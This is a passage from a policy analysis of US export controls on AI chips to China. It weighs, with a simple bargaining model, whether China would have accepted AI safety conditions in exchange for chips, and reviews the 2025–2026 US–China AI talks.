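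Licences are also worth less while Chinese companies can get the same computing power elsewhere. A company that rents Blackwells in Malaysia needs H200s in Shanghai less, so BIS's remote-access rule should make the H200 more valuable to it. But Beijing, which would have to make any concession, evidently values the chip less than the companies do.

### Data that would narrow the estimates

The most useful missing figure is how much computing power Chinese companies rent, because its range is far wider than that of any other figure. Cloud companies could count this by the location of each customer's parent company. The November 2026 rule will give BIS part of the answer through licence applications for large rentals, but rentals below the threshold will not need a licence. The rule also requires monthly reports on chips sent to American companies in South-East Asia and Brazil, showing who received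 the chips, how many and with what TPP, according to The National Law Review (2026). BIS has no duty to publish these reports.

The main unknown about smuggling is the share of cases that go undetected, which is currently a guess. Stock checks at large buyers outside China would help to measure it. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators have so far looked mainly where they already had suspicions. Checking a random sample of companies would show how common such shortfalls are.

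To estimate Huawei's output, analysts would need to know how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) China's manufacturers produce and how much of it works. They could also take apart new Ascend chips to see where the parts came from. A teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which showed that Huawei was still relying on foreign supplies.

The H200 should be the easiest chip to count, because Nvidia knows how many it has shipped, BIS knows how many it has licensed, and Chinese customs knows how many have crossed from Hong Kong. ChinaTalk's analysts argued that they should not have had to guess at so much of China's total, and urged Washington to set up its own monitoring. Until it does, public estimates of H200 deliveries will depend on Nvidia's combined revenue figure for its Hopper chips and on unnamed sources.

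## Would China have accepted a safety condition?

The United States apparently never asked China to accept a safety condition in return for chips, so nobody knows how Beijing would have answered. The two governments began talks on AI risks in 2026, but American officials kept chips out of them. Any judgement about what China would have accepted has to be based on how it responded to other offers.

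### No sign of an offer

No public account of the 2025 trade talks mentions a request that China test its models, report incidents or limit training. The agreement signed in late June 2025 is still secret, but Bessent and Lutnick spoke freely about what they had obtained. They would probably have mentioned a Chinese promise on AI safety, since it would have given them an answer to their critics in Congress.

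The evidence from 2026 is more direct. After the Beijing summit in May, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting" (The Standard, *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*). In September Washington proposed that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents, and Greer said export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for that discussion (The Jakarta Post, *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier*, 2026). Days later he said the American side had taken "off the table" all export controls that were national security issues (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026), although Bessent had called one of those controls a negotiating chip in July 2025.

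Beijing doesn't seem to have suggested an exchange either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that Xi had regularly raised export controls with President Biden. China's list of results from the September 2026 summit, published in Beijing Review's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), does not mention export controls.

### A simple bargaining model

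China's answer would have depended on the value of the chips, how likely the supply was to last, the cost of the safety condition, and what chips China could get without agreeing. Suppose a hypothetical buyer values a supply of chips at V, the supply has a probability p of lasting, and the condition would cost the buyer c. The buyer gains by agreeing if c is less than p × V. If the buyer can get chips worth U without agreeing, c has to be less than p × V − U.

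| Value of the chips (V) | Chance that supply lasts (p) | Value available without the condition (U) | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 90 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 0 | 24 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 90 (the same chips) | 0 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 70 (weaker chips) | 20 |

The units are arbitrary, and none of the numbers is an estimate for China. In the third row the buyer can get the same chips without the condition, so accepting even a slightly burdensome condition would leave it worse off. The model also simplifies the risk of a cut-off. Chips delivered before a cut-off would keep working, which makes an unreliable supply worth more than p × V. But a company that had written its software for Nvidia's chips would have to pay to move it to other chips, which makes the supply worth less.

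### The terms of the model and the record

The United States has been an unreliable supplier. It banned the A800 and H800 after about a year, banned the H20 chip 17 months after its announcement, and reversed the H20 ban three months later, as Becher notes. Greer called the controls "fluid" in May 2026 and said they "change over time". In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that Chinese authorities avoid American chips because Washington could exploit China's dependence on them at any time. A Chinese planner therefore had little reason to set p near 0.9.

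Chinese substitutes make American chips less valuable to Chinese buyers. According to The Korea Times, the market research firm TrendForce expects Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2026, while foreign suppliers' share falls from 34 to 21 per cent. Those shares are a poor guide to what buyers prefer, because both governments were restricting Nvidia's sales. By May, shortages of computing power had forced many Chinese AI services to ration use, according to The Standard, so the companies still had strong reasons to want American chips.

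Beijing values American AI chips less than Chinese companies do. Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that Beijing wanted to keep Chinese "investment focused on their own domestic industry", according to ARY News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

Washington had two good opportunities to attach a safety condition, just before it promised H20 licences in July 2025 and just before Trump approved the H200 that December. Chinese companies could not legally buy the chip in question at either point, although they could smuggle chips or rent them abroad. Once BIS had begun licensing H200s without a safety condition, the buyer was in the position described in the third row of the table. Getting China to accept a condition after that would have required Washington to threaten to withdraw the licences or offer something better, such as Blackwell chips.

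Testing whether a model can help make biological weapons costs a large developer little. Five of China's ten leading developers of general-purpose models had published safety test results with at least one release in the previous year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). A condition requiring only such tests would have cost those five almost nothing and changed little about their behaviour.

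Politically, accepting the condition would have been harder. The Korea Times reported that before the September talks Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. A condition written in Washington and enforced through American export licences would have matched that warning exactly.

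Limits on training would have been even harder for Beijing to accept, because they could keep China behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. It proposes a deal that binds both countries, with the threat of restricted trade to get China to accept it. Reciprocal limits would be easier for Beijing to accept, but they would also bind American developers.

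A demanding condition, such as American inspections or a cap on training, would probably have failed at any time since 2025. China limited purchases of the H20 and H200 even when they came with no safety condition, so it is unlikely to have accepted inspectors to get more of them. A mild condition on a small number of chips was more likely to succeed. Chinese officials were reportedly willing to let companies buy some H200s for training, and those first chips were worth much more to them than the next several hundred thousand.

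The security conditions in the January 2026 rule are the closest thing to a test. The ten or so Chinese companies approved by May were probably willing to disclose something about their operations to get the chips, but the sales stalled anyway. According to ARY News, a Reuters source said that companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, and that unspecified changes on the American side were partly responsible. If those changes were the new conditions, even security conditions may have been close to the limit of what Beijing would tolerate.

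### Why a continuing supply gives more leverage

Delivering chips in stages gives a buyer a reason to keep its promises only while it expects another delivery. Whether it expects one depends on the seller's reliability as well as its own conduct.

Suppose a Chinese company receives chips worth 20 each year and spends 8 a year on the testing and reporting it has promised. If it believes that complying gives it a 90 per cent chance of receiving next year's chips and that a breach gives it none, it complies, because the expected gain of 18 exceeds the cost of 8. If it put the chance at 30 per cent, the expected gain would be only 6, and it would stop complying.

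The threat to cut off supply therefore works only if the supplier is otherwise dependable. Washington would gain leverage by stopping deliveries to a company that skipped its tests, but it loses leverage if it stops them for reasons unrelated to the buyer's conduct, because buyers then expect to lose the chips however they behave. The H20 ban of April 2025 applied to every Chinese customer at once, and none could have avoided it by behaving better.

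Renting is the most continuous way to supply computing power. A cloud company in Malaysia can end a customer's access within hours and can keep records of what the customer ran. BIS could make safety tests a condition of the licences that large rentals to Chinese companies now require. The condition could then apply to Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not get legally at home. But a rental that is easy to cut off creates the kind of vulnerability that MacCarthy says Beijing wants to avoid. Chinese companies might accept such terms more readily than their government would.

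### What the Gulf states agreed to

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia accepted conditions for American chips, but in circumstances that made agreement much easier. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus there. The White House said the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE. The UAE also promised to bring its national security rules closer to Washington's, with protections against the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati technology company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

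Neither Gulf state had a chip industry to protect, and Huawei could not have supplied them on a similar scale. Both wanted to invest in AI, so the UAE's investment promise was a smaller concession than it would have been for a reluctant buyer. American companies were also due to run much of the Abu Dhabi campus, which gave Washington people on site and its own reason to keep supplying chips. In the model, V and p were high and U was low for the Gulf states. China, by contrast, had its own chipmakers and could not rely on the United States as a supplier. From January 2026, it was also offered H200s without having to promise any investment.

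The 2025 Gulf announcements focused on investment and security, but an earlier agreement came closer to a safety condition. When Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments a binding assurance that they would develop and deploy AI securely and responsibly. G42 depended on Microsoft as an investor and cloud provider, and no large Chinese developer has that relationship with an American company.

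### The AI talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold official talks on AI. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the plan the following week, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported, but the White House fact sheet on the summit did not mention AI. The talks would be the two governments' first on AI under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

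The AI talks took place in New York on 20 September. Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng, who had also negotiated the trade truce, discussed AI at the same meeting as tariffs and farm goods. China's Commerce Ministry described it as the first AI dialogue held under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The state news agency's report that day, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had only one sentence on AI. Because the same people handled both AI and trade, either side could easily have proposed exchanging chips for safety commitments, but Greer's remarks suggest that the American side chose not to.

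At the Washington summit a few days later, the presidents approved the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House named the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would call for using the channel or what information each side would share.

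In a November speech, Bessent set out more ambitious aims. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI.

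BIS issued its remote-access rule on 16 November, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the November 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there is no published definition of a major operation or of what human involvement requires. In Xinhua's account, quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

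| Summit in 2026 | Result on AI | Where it is recorded | Chips at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold an official dialogue | Chinese Foreign Ministry | About ten Chinese buyers approved for H200s, no deliveries |
| Washington, September | Dialogue set up, incident channel agreed | Both governments' lists of results | H200s licensed but Beijing limiting imports |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent's interview | Remote-access rule issued three days earlier |

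After Shenzhen, the incident channel was still an agreement in principle, and it remained unclear what it would cover and how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It is also unclear whether officials held the dialogue session planned for November.

### Did the talks need chips?

One reading of these talks is that the two countries can cooperate on AI safety without any concession on chips, because both would suffer from an accident or a terrorist attack. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States unilaterally gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. It did so because a Soviet accident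 would have endangered Americans too, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Former American officials made a similar argument about the renewed AI talks in July, telling Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that the talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

The order of events in November supports this reading. MacCarthy predicted six days before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue would survive both the scandal at Nvidia and tighter chip rules. Xi was still calling for cooperation on AI risks three days after BIS issued the remote-access rule. Bessent also announced progress that week, which he could not have done if China had made all progress conditional on chips.

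Alternatively, the talks may have produced little because Washington offered nothing in return for a larger commitment. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, notes that no agreement was signed in May and that Chinese customs was blocking H200s that Washington had licensed. This weakens the case for H200s as an inducement, since Beijing was holding up chips it could already have. The case has to rest on what Washington was still withholding, such as Blackwell chips and unlimited rentals abroad. China might have given more for those, but nobody has asked it.

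Both governments also had reasons unrelated to chips to avoid burdensome commitments. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry had dismissed calls from American AI executives to slow development as "fear-mongering", The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reported. Selling China more chips would not have secured limits on AI that Trump opposed for the United States.

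The three results of 2026 require very little of either government. Holding talks and setting up a channel for warnings require no change to any AI system, and neither government has to prove that its commanders remain involved in military decisions. The two countries can therefore reach modest understandings while Washington tightens its chip rules, but this is almost no evidence of whether they would accept commitments that slow a developer down or let foreigners examine its models. For those commitments, equal limits on American developers would probably matter more to Beijing than another batch of H200s, because it says it fears being held in second place.

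### What would settle it

The American instructions for the New York talks and the notes of what He Lifeng said there would show whether anyone considered offering chips and whether the Chinese side hinted at terms it would accept. The same records from London and Busan would test the conclusion that nobody raised a safety condition in 2025.

The dialogue could provide evidence within a year or so. If China agreed to share test results for unreleased models, or to give notice of very large training runs, while the controls stayed in force, that would show that chips were not needed to win its agreement. If Chinese negotiators began asking for looser controls in return, as Washington might have expected after the complaints at the 2024 Geneva talks, that would support the second reading. Continued silence would fit both readings, since Beijing may want American chips less than it did.

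Only a real offer would test the bargaining model. Washington could let a few Chinese companies rent Blackwell chips abroad above the licensing threshold, for a guaranteed two years, if they tested their new models for dangerous abilities and shared the results. The offer would need to be the only legal way to rent that much computing power, since a company with an unconditional alternative would have no reason to agree. Acceptance would show that a company wanted the chips more than it minded the condition. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the company might doubt the guarantee, object to the tests or be following instructions from Beijing. Washington could learn more by offering some companies a one-year guarantee and others a three-year one. If more companies accepted the longer guarantee, distrust of American supply would be part of the obstacle. If all refused, the cause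 would more likely be the tests or Beijing.
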